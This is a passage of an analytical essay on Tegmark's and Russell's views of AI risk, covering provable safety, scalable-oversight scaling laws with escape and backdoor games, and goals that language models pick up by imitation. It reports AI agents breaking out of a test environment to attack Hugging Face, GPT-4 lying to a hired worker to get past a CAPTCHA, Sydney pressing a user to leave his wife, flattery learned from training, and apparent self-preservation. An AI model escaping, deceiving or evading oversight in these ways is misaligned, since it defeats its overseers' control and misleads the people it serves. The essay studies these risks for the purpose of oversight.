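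As evidence, Tegmark repeated a story from Musk about meeting senior Chinese officials in the spring of 2023. Musk said he warned them that a Chinese superintelligence would end up running China in place of the Communist Party, and that they looked dismayed. Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. This is weak evidence, because the story is second-hand and China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Stronger evidence is that the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese AI company, signed the 2025 statement, as The Cognitive Revolution's host noted.

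Tegmark's argument works only if each government believes that superintelligence is uncontrollable and that its rival believes this too. A government that trusted its engineers to control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to race to build one. Companies could also use the same chips and many of the same methods to build an AI tool or a superintelligence, so a rival would find it hard to tell from outside which they were building.

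This was still the main objection a year later. In an essay at the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. Unlike Tegmark, he also has a plan in case China refuses and chooses to race, which is to resume research as slowly as America can without falling behind.

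### The autumn of 2026

Tegmark continued to argue that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he praised the company but said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He also called current AI systems inherently unpredictable, which fits poorly with his advice to the Senate. That advice had assumed that people could control a large category of general-purpose systems.

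The category looked even smaller that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The agents were not superintelligent. A licence required only before release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. Tegmark's 2023 proposal addressed this gap better because it also called for safety checks before training began.

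The attack helped change what AI companies were willing to say. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI research. A year earlier, Tegmark had not persuaded any of the chief executives to sign his statement. Amodei also wanted the law to require outside audits of every leading American developer. He stays in Camp A because he rejects a prohibition, but he now supports the binding rules that Tegmark associated with Camp B.

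On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document that sets no penalties and leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name. This strengthens Ball's first objection, because a prohibition on superintelligence would be a prohibition on all AI in the White House's vocabulary.

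It is unclear what Tegmark himself said about the companies' calls or the accord. He was no longer FLI's president; the institute was calling him its founder and chair by February, and Anthony Aguirre was president and chief executive by June. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Aguirre welcomed an earlier order from Trump but said voluntary frameworks "are not enough". On 28 September FLI's policy director called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit their use of AI to improve AI. The accord falls short of the standard Tegmark set in February because it leaves safety to the companies' own policies.

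By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders had moved partway towards his first condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree to limit how intelligent a superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. However, this would be an agreement among companies that let development continue in stages. The full prohibition had some support in Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence".

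### Two futures in place of twelve

In his closing statement against Ball, Tegmark described only two paths. People could keep improving AI tools and remain in charge, or companies could build a superintelligence that would make human work worthless and probably take over. He called the second path "ridiculously unambitious" and thought people would have to choose a path within a year or two.

*Life 3.0* was far more open to living with superintelligences than Tegmark is today. In two of the book's futures, people deliberately stop short of superintelligence, but neither resembles the prosperous world of controllable tools that he now recommends. He also no longer presents life with a superintelligence as a reasonable thing to choose now.

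In his Senate statement, Tegmark presented FLI's work since 2014 as one continuous effort. In the debate with Ball, he said he campaigns because he is an optimist who wants his child to have an amazing future. He did not describe his turn to campaigning as a change of mind in either place. He did say that AI had advanced faster than expected. Six years earlier, most professors he knew had thought that machines with a human-level command of language were decades away. If superintelligence may be only a few years off, he has less time to let readers compare possible futures.

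Tegmark has therefore amended claim 6, which left people to choose among many futures. He now tells them which future to choose, though he still wants the public to decide. The second condition of the 2025 statement would give the public a veto, which no company offers.

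## Tegmark's proposals for provable safety and his estimates of losing control

Tegmark wants governments to prohibit superintelligence at least until scientists agree that people can control it. In 2023 he proposed that computers run a powerful AI's programs only if the AI can prove that they are safe. In 2025 he and three colleagues at MIT estimated how often weaker AI systems would succeed in supervising stronger ones, and most of their estimates were low.

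### Checking a proof instead of trusting an AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling AI by relying on the fact that a proof can be much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians may need centuries to find a proof that a computer can check in seconds. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, so people could let an AI they do not trust find a proof and then check it with a program simple enough to understand. One such checker, for a formal mathematical language called Metamath, is 300 lines long.

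Their plan has four steps:

1. An AI discovers the knowledge and methods that a task requires.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must and must not do.
3. An AI writes the program.
4. An AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification.

The computer runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

Suppose a hospital wants a program for a pump that gives a patient painkiller on request, but never more than 10 milligrams a day. The program keeps a running total, *T*, which starts each day at 0. When the patient requests a dose *d*, the program works out *T* + *d*. If the answer is 10 or less, the pump delivers the dose and *T* + *d* becomes the new total. Otherwise the pump does nothing and *T* stays the same. The specification is that *T* never exceeds 10, and the AI submits this proof:

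1. At the start of the day *T* is 0, which is less than 10.
2. If *T* is at most 10 and the program refuses a dose, *T* does not change, so it is still at most 10.
3. If the program allows a dose, then *T* + *d* is at most 10. That is the new total, so the new total is at most 10.
4. *T* therefore stays at or below 10 after any number of requests.

The checker confirms that each line follows from the program, from an earlier line or from a rule of logic. Testers could try a million sequences of requests and miss the one that goes wrong, but the proof covers every sequence. If the AI had written a program that checked only whether *T* was below 10 before each dose, line 3 would not follow. The checker would reject the proof without needing a test that finds the failure, such as a 5-milligram dose for someone who has already had 9.

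The proof is valid, but the pump can still give the patient an overdose because the specification doesn't rule out negative doses. After delivering 10 milligrams, the pump might receive a faulty request for −5. It would deliver nothing, but the recorded total *T* would drop to 5. The patient could then have another 5 milligrams, making 15 in all, without *T* ever exceeding 10. The specification limits *T*, not the amount of drug in the patient's body, as the hospital intended. A person has to notice this, because the checker only compares the program with the specification.

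Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally run will generally not be neural networks, which underlie every language model, because neural networks look too messy inside for proofs. An AI would learn with a neural network and then turn what it had learned into ordinary code. Alternatively, a second AI would examine the network and extract the code, using methods from mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro think the code could run as efficiently as the network. They concede that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can convert all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so companies would have to replace their main product to follow the plan.

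The plan also covers hardware. AI chips would run only code that came with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would fill only orders that came with one. Chips could also stop working after an expiry date, outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stopped sending them digital tokens. The chips would thus enforce the licensing rules that Tegmark wants.

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the "only path" to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. If nobody can prove that a system is safe, they argue, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a malicious superintelligence may find it. But when no proof exists, the theorem guarantees only that the axioms allow an unsafe situation, which may be impossible in reality if the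 axioms describe the world loosely. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The lack of a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not show that a system is dangerous.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark joined Russell, Bengio and fourteen others in a broader proposal the following year. Four of them had realised at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 that they were working along similar lines. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. In their view, a guarantee needs three parts:

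- a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if the AI takes a given action;
- a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation;
- a *verifier*, which works out whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

One of their easier examples is an AI that translates a program from one programming language into another. The world model contains little more than assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of the security flaws on a given list. A much harder example is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would reject any sequence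 whose risk of harmful use was above a set limit.

This proposal is less strict than the one from 2023 because the guarantee can be a probability and some parts of the system can be neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, with no numerical guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

Tegmark's proposals also include Russell's remedy from *Human Compatible*, a machine that learns human preferences from people's behaviour. A verifier might then prove that the machine benefits the person it serves. This would be difficult because different sets of preferences can often explain the same behaviour, and even unlimited data may not show which set is right.

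A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for *n* steps. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

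### Proofs about the physical world

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay. Engineers used formal methods to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

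Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate the whole body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone. In 2022 they could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs of this kind would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The objection is older than either proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories.

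Harm is also hard to define. A chatbot's advice may help one person and hurt another, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a capable AI may then satisfy the measure while causing the harm that the measure was meant to prevent.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated most of these objections and give three replies about the world model. The model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model would produce a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs would be written down for others to challenge. They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would mean accurate models of the world are possible.

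That last argument is incomplete because an AI needs to predict only one harmful effect of its plan to cause harm deliberately, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful effect, including unintended ones. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot read or check.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifying harm is a serious difficulty but say that most other approaches face it too. They suggest using several specifications at once and having AI systems look for cases where two of them conflict. They would also monitor the AI while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the world model's predictions started to fail. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that work can begin before anyone knows how to specify "Don't harm humans", because simpler specifications would be very useful. Such specifications could require, for example, that nobody can access a computer without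 a password or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain known pathogens.

A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that he ignores these modest goals and attacks only the most extreme one. The complaint is partly fair, though Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to judge the risk of any DNA sequence. The modest goals are much more realistic because engineers can design a lock or a chip whose behaviour is simple enough for proofs. But a DNA synthesizer that blocks a list of known pathogens might still make a new one. Proofs can protect particular systems against a hostile AI long before they can show that everything the AI does is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds likewise welcomes verified software but does not think it can replace other safety work.

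### What machine-written mathematics changes

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the programs and writing the proofs, and they expected AI to make both much easier. The best system they cited had proved 82.6 percent of the Metamath theorems it tried, all of which people had already proved. AI has since been applied to famous unsolved problems. According to the blog post *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. That November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's AI, Claude, though Common Dreams reported that the claim was still unverified.

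These results suggest that Tegmark and Omohundro were right about how quickly AI would learn to find proofs. They also show the value of a mechanical checker. Experts may need months to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, but if it is in a formal language, a small program can check it, and people need only make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Progress in mathematics helps much less with specifications and world models. A specification such as "do not harm anyone" is not exact, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which was stated exactly long before any AI worked on it. A proof also cannot establish how a virus behaves in the body; scientists have to learn that from experiments.

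Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted to train the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have few ways to seek power in it. Using Claude to write the proofs would lose that protection, because Claude is a general-purpose system that knows a great deal about people. The checker would still catch an invalid proof, but people would be relying on a powerful and knowledgeable AI to help them write the specification.

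### Rating overseers like chess players

Companies cannot yet prove that their most powerful AI systems are safe. A common alternative is to have weaker, trusted systems supervise stronger, untrusted ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, estimates how often this would work.

They borrow the Elo system, which rates chess players so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the overseen system's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

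*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50 percent chance of success. That chance falls to 24 percent when the overseer is 200 points behind and to 9 percent when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. In each game, a model received one rating as the overseer and another as the system being overseen. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In their theory, extra general ability makes no difference until a player is capable of playing the game at all, which is why a toddler loses every game of chess. Skill then rises in a straight line with general ability until the player can't improve further, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw.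 Results from a simple counting game roughly confirmed this pattern.

The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success when the other system is 400 points ahead in *general* ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two debaters and decides who is right | 51.7% |
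| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the game's much higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that oversight worked better there. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight, which is encouraging for developers who can improve the overseer. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the overseen system more than the overseer.

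These rates already assume that developers supervise in the best number of stages. In nested oversight, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game over opponents of equal general ability, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. A single stage would control a system 1,000 points above the first overseer only 3 percent of the time. With five stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and all five succeed 25 percent of the time. With ten stages, each one is easier, but the overall chance drops to 19 percent because there are more chances to fail.

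The success rates in these games are better evidence about which kinds of oversight improve as models do than about the chance of a real escape. The models were playing roles assigned by the researchers, and talking about an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. In Wargames, another language model decided who had won. The researchers tested only single stages and calculated the results for several by assuming that a failure at one stage does not affect the next. In reality, an AI that deceived its overseer might help the next AI do the same. These problems could make the estimates too optimistic, but the games also leave out protections that real developers have, such as examining a model's internal workings.

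### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues hope more realistic tests will eventually give the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. They call this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Compton and his colleagues supposedly estimated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, put his estimate at less than 3 in 100,000. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing the Guardian, puts it at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about 90 times lower.

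Tegmark's own figure for AI is far higher. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that he had made a similar calculation and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, archived by News Sniffer).

The main text of the oversight paper contains no such estimate. The overseers in Backdoor Code and Wargames failed about 90 percent of the time, so the number may come from there. If so, Tegmark would have to assume that a superintelligence will be about 400 points more capable than its overseer, that it will try to escape, and that developers will have no other means of stopping it. The first assumption could easily be too optimistic, since a superintelligence might be much further ahead, while the other two could be too pessimistic. The 90 percent figure is best read as his judgement rather than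 a measurement.

The Compton constant is the chance of losing control of a superintelligence *if* somebody builds one, whereas Ord's 1 in 10 (claim 8) is the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. Ord's estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence or that researchers first learn how to control one. Experts also disagree widely about the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues report that Hinton thinks a loss of control is the likely default, that Amodei has put the probability at 10 to 20 percent, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

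The risk of losing control also depends on how often developers try to put a new superintelligence under supervision. Suppose they try every τ years, each attempt has a probability *p* of failing, and a single failure is permanent. The chance that people are still in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). With one attempt a year and a 10 percent risk each time, that chance falls to one half in about 6.6 years. At 1 percent it takes 69 years. At 1 in 10,000, the yearly limit that American regulators use for damage to a reactor core, it takes about 6,900. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by making attempts less frequent as well as safer.

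Tegmark wants the companies to do these calculations themselves. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that if several companies used an agreed method, this would create political pressure for safety rules. But the four games give failure rates from 48 to 91 percent for the same difference in ability, so a company could choose the test that gave the most convenient result. Outsiders would have to be able to inspect the assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues also want for safety specifications.

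By 2026 Tegmark was describing loss of control as something that had already begun. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, he told Democracy Now!, in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that the incident was a "canary in the coal mine". He later went further in an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, saying that humans had already lost control of AI, according to the Greek Newsbomb report *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* ("AI is already out of control"). He was partly talking about companies trapped in a race that none of them can leave. This is a much broader sense of losing control than in the oversight paper, where the Compton constant concerns a superintelligence that escapes.

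### Control in *Life 3.0*

Before ChatGPT, Tegmark had already listed verification in *Life 3.0* as one of four main areas of technical safety research, along with validation, security and control. Verification means making sure that engineers built a system correctly, and validation means making sure that they built the right system. In the pump example, the checker does the verification, but the negative dose is a failure of validation.

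In his book, Tegmark set stricter requirements about human values than he does in his later proposals. TimesLIVE's 2017 review, *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots*, uses the example of an AI meant to maximise human happiness that decides to connect everyone's brain to a pleasant virtual reality, to show how difficult it is to choose the right goal. Robin Hanson's review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, quotes Tegmark's conclusion that people must solve both goal alignment and the ethical question of which goals to choose "before any superintelligence is developed".

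In 2023 he and Omohundro instead looked for protection that would work even if an AI had bad goals. They called efforts to align AI with human preferences valuable but inadequate, and were willing to start with narrow prohibitions that don't require a complete account of human values. They traced this approach to a talk Tegmark gave in 2018, a year after the book, so language models can't have been its original cause.

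Their paper, dated 6 September 2023, describes how people could control even a superintelligence. Seven weeks later, Tegmark told the Senate that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. He might say that a superintelligence limited to proven programs would no longer fit that definition, but he did not make this exception in his statement. His 2025 call for a prohibition is more consistent with the paper because it allows that superintelligence might be controllable.

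## Russell on language models and the goals they acquire

Stuart Russell, who helped write the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, has argued since the spring of 2023 that a language model may pick up goals nobody gave it, because it learns to imitate human writing. This adds to the danger he described in *Human Compatible*, which arises when people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. He has always doubted that language models alone will lead to AGI, by which he means machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant respect.

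### Goals that come with the text

Russell made the argument in several interviews that spring and set it out step by step in July for a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* starts from how developers train a language model. Russell classes this as imitation learning, in which an AI system learns to copy the behaviour of another intelligent system. Each word a person writes is a decision to use that word in that context, and the model learns to imitate those decisions.

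People choose their words to achieve goals. A politician wants high office, a journalist wants readers to keep reading, and someone in a chat room may want a stranger to marry them. A system that has to produce the same words will do better if it has the same kinds of goals. Russell calls each goal a "mode" of writing and compares it to a language, because a multilingual model learns a separate mode for each language even though its training text mixes them together. Similarly, he expects that something in a conversation activates a goal and that the model then tends to produce words that help achieve it.

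A little probability theory shows how this could happen in a system that only predicts text. If *g* stands for a goal the writer might have, the probability that word *w* comes next after text *t* is

P(*w* | *t*) = Σ P(*g* | *t*) × P(*w* | *t*, *g*)

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The first factor is the chance that somebody with that goal wrote the text so far, and the second is the chance that such a person would write *w* next. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are attempts at seduction, and that a certain kind of remark is 50 times as common in those as in the rest. One such remark raises the chance that this is a seduction from 1 percent to about 34 percent, and a second raises it to about 96 percent. From then on, the best prediction is almost exactly what a seducer would write. Nobody programs this sum into a model, but a model that predicts well has to come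 close to its result.

Finally, Russell argues that nobody can check which goals a model has. Researchers can look at all of its adjustable numbers and still not understand how they produce the output. He told the senators that models may be forming their own objectives and that "we have no way to find out what they are". Reinforcement learning from people's rankings does not help. He told CNN that it amounts to saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" and hoping that the model behaves better next time.

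### Sydney and the garden rake

Russell's main example is a conversation from February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used an early version of GPT-4. Sydney told Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When he changed the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him some advice and then went back to declaring its love. Russell thinks something Roose wrote activated a "marry me" goal in the chatbot. He said on the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos that there could be other explanations but that this was the natural one.

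The rake is the most telling detail, because a system that responded only to the latest message would have kept talking about rakes. A less alarming explanation is that a model's own output becomes part of the text it has to continue. After several pages of declarations of love, another is very likely, and a question about rakes does little to change that. Just as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without wanting anyone dead, Sydney may have been producing a lovesick character's lines without wanting anything.

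On this view, imitating people who have goals does not necessarily give a model a lasting goal of its own. Whatever Sydney was pursuing could have vanished when the conversation ended. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then clearing the chatbot's memory of them. That makes sense as a remedy for a temporary mode, but it would not remove a goal that the model carried from one conversation to the next. The difference matters for claims 2 and 3 because an agent has reason to protect itself, or to hide its intentions until it is stronger, only if it will still have the same goal later.

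Russell accepts part of this objection. He told the senators that the goals a model acquires need not be consistent, because its training text comes from millions of people with different purposes. The same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on how each conversation went. When CNN's interviewer mentioned sceptics who doubted that ChatGPT had its own goals, and asked how much of the excitement was hype, Russell talked about how intelligent the models were and did not return to goals.

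He comes closest to an answer when he points out that short-lived goals can also do harm. If hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every day, he told the senators, the chatbots might gradually make the public more hostile to China and a nuclear war more likely. This could happen without any machine planning it, but only if the models pushed most people in the same direction. His own example of global warming suggests that they might push people in opposite directions, in which case, he says, the risk is polarisation.

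Since 2023 the distinction between a mode and a lasting goal has become less clear. Much of what an agent reads and writes stays in its input for the whole job, so a goal activated early could influence everything it does until the job is finished. In *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, an early 2026 interview, Sinha asked Russell what would come after ChatGPT, and Russell described agents as a "half-step" that companies had already taken. One strange conversation from 2023 is weak evidence of how such agents behave, and controlled experiments are better.

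In Russell's other example on Radio Davos, testers asked GPT-4 how it would get into a website protected by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. In his telling, it worked out that it could pay someone to solve the puzzle, and it told the worker that it needed help because it had a visual impairment. The testers supplied the goal but not the idea of lying, so the example is better evidence for something like claim 2, that a system may find objectionable means to an ordinary end, than for the idea that models acquire goals by imitation.

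### An addition to the book's argument

In *Human Compatible*, the robot that removes the acid from the oceans does what its designers literally asked for. A language model with its own goals would be a different kind of failure, because its developers might get the accurate text predictions they asked for along with goals that nobody requested. Rewriting the objective more carefully would not obviously help, since a model that imitates people better might also imitate their ambitions better.

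Russell presents this danger as an addition to the one in his book. In the CNN interview he said that a model trained on human text would naturally end up with goals similar to people's. He also repeated that existing AI technology relies on fixed objectives and that a powerful machine with the wrong objective would in effect be playing chess against humanity. He returned to the older argument in *TI pioneer*, an interview with ERR Novaator, the science site of Estonia's public broadcaster. He said that designers cannot put everything that matters into a single measure of performance, and that he had overlooked this problem when he wrote the first edition of his textbook in 1994.

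The September 2023 reissue of Russell's *Human Compatible* keeps the ten original chapters, including the two that set out his remedy, and adds an afterword of about 25 pages on developments from 2019 to 2023. Russell probably did not think that language models had made his argument obsolete, since he would then have rewritten or withdrawn those two chapters.

A single chatbot might also pose both dangers, by picking up human goals from its training text and then a badly chosen objective from its later training. Russell told ERR Novaator that reinforcement learning teaches chatbots to flatter, because they learn to give the answers users expect even when those answers are false. The developers want truthful and helpful answers but reward approval, which is the kind of mistake the book describes.

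If Russell is right about imitation, language models acquire human-like goals without anyone building them in, which affects Bostrom's claim that a simple goal would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. Russell does not find this reassuring, because he thinks almost any personal goal, from finding a marriage partner to becoming rich and powerful, would cause problems if a machine pursued it. An ambitious person has to deal with other people of roughly equal ability, whereas a much more capable machine would not.

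Yoshua Bengio applied the same reasoning to survival in a World Economic Forum podcast, suggesting that AI systems may show signs of self-preservation partly because pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who do not want to die. This differs from Bostrom's explanation because a system that had copied the human wish to live would not first need to work out that survival serves its other goals.

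Russell's remedy also has machines learn from what people do, but they would help people achieve their goals rather than adopt those goals as their own. From a love letter, a machine of the kind he recommends would infer that the writer wants to marry somebody, and it might help with the wedding. A machine that imitated people would learn to write love letters. Russell told the senators that it may be appropriate for a language model to pursue human-like goals on behalf of people, but not on its own behalf. He saw no obvious way to solve the problem without giving up the idea that language models in their present form are a good route to general-purpose AI.

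### Clever pieces of paper

In 2023 Russell was unsure how intelligent language models were. He told CNN that a sheet of paper can sound intelligent because an intelligent person wrote the words on it, and that nobody knew where language models fell between the paper and a human being. Yet he told Radio Davos that companies had in effect added hundreds of millions or billions of "human-sized intellects" to the world, different from ours because they had read far more than any person could. In both interviews he called language models one piece of a jigsaw puzzle and said nobody yet knew how to fit it to the others.

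In his Senate testimony, Russell was more specific about what language models lacked. A model had no memory apart from the text in front of it. It passed its input through a fixed number of layers before producing any output, so it could not take longer over a harder question, and this made it bad at complicated plans. It also contradicted itself and made things up, which suggested to Russell that its answers were not based on a coherent picture of the world. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. He told CNN that a model could have seen thousands or even millions of chess games and still suggest a nonsensical move by about the eighteenth move of a new game.

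He thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI on their own, and he noted reports that developers were running out of good text. In his view, AGI still needed conceptual breakthroughs in three areas:

- a design that necessarily gives the system a consistent model of the world;
- a way of learning and making discoveries that builds on earlier results;
- a way to plan and manage activity over long periods.

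He illustrated the second with LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. LIGO drew on hundreds of years of physics, and he said nobody had even the beginning of an idea how a language model could do anything similar.

Russell was still worried about AGI. He reminded the senators that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Because a missing breakthrough may take decades or a day, Russell wanted people to prepare before they knew which. But he told Radio Davos that he was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 going rogue, since it planned badly. He said people could much more easily misuse it, for example to write a million personalised pieces of propaganda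 in a morning.

### Can they add now?

Russell also told the senators that language models could not do multi-digit addition correctly, despite having seen millions of examples and hundreds of explanations. UC Davis' *Stuart Russell*, a set of course slides on his ideas, has three more mistakes by an early ChatGPT:

- It gave the largest even number as 9,999,999,998, although there is no largest even number.
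- When a user started with 20 euros and gave 10 to a friend, it said that the two of them had 30 euros in total.
- It said that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other.

In his testimony, Russell dates the elephant answers to 6 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out. By the time he used them in July 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4. He now calls GPT-4 a significant step forward because it could reason about things that were clearly not in its training data.

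Addition shows why the early models struggled and what has changed. The sum of 4,999 and 5,000 is 9,999, but the sum of 4,999 and 5,001 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. People add from right to left and carry as they go, but a model that answers immediately writes from left to right. It has to work out all the carrying before it writes the first digit, and long numbers can need more steps than the model has layers.

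A reasoning model can write out a sum column by column before it answers, and an agent can run a one-line program to do the sum. Addition is therefore no longer a good example of something the leading systems cannot do, though a model that must answer immediately without tools may still make mistakes with very long numbers.

No published retest of the other three questions is known. Current models are very unlikely to get them wrong, given what AI can now do in research mathematics. Less than four years after ChatGPT's answer about the largest even number, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

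A system that succeeds on hard problems can still fail on easy ones, as Russell's own research shows. His group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 Elo points above the best human player, who should therefore win fewer than one game in 300 against them. Yet an average player could beat one with an unusual but legal style that would not trouble a human opponent. Nobody had noticed this flaw because the programs played superbly in familiar positions. The individual failures of 2023 are mostly outdated, but his more general warning that impressive results can hide a basic weakness still applies.

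### A 25 percent chance

By 2026 developers had added part of what Russell had found missing. He told ERR Novaator that a model can now deliberate before it answers, which he said is clearly necessary because some questions are too hard to answer immediately. He compared this to chess, where a player makes some moves instantly and has to think hard about others.

Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) in an interview on 29 January that reasoning models are closer to AGI than language models alone, but probably still not enough. He described them as language models combined with classical algorithms that systematically try out many steps. This description fits game-playing programs such as AlphaGo better than o1 and its successors, whose reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. If he underestimates what that training can achieve, he may also think AGI needs more new ideas than it does.

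Russell said that new ideas were necessary but declined to tell Handelsblatt what they were. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that the breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst. He gave Sinha a matching estimate, a 75 percent chance that the push for AGI fails because of current technical limits. Both figures concern the present wave of spending, not whether AGI will ever arrive. He considers success the worse outcome in some ways, because people would then have machines more powerful than themselves without knowing how to control them.

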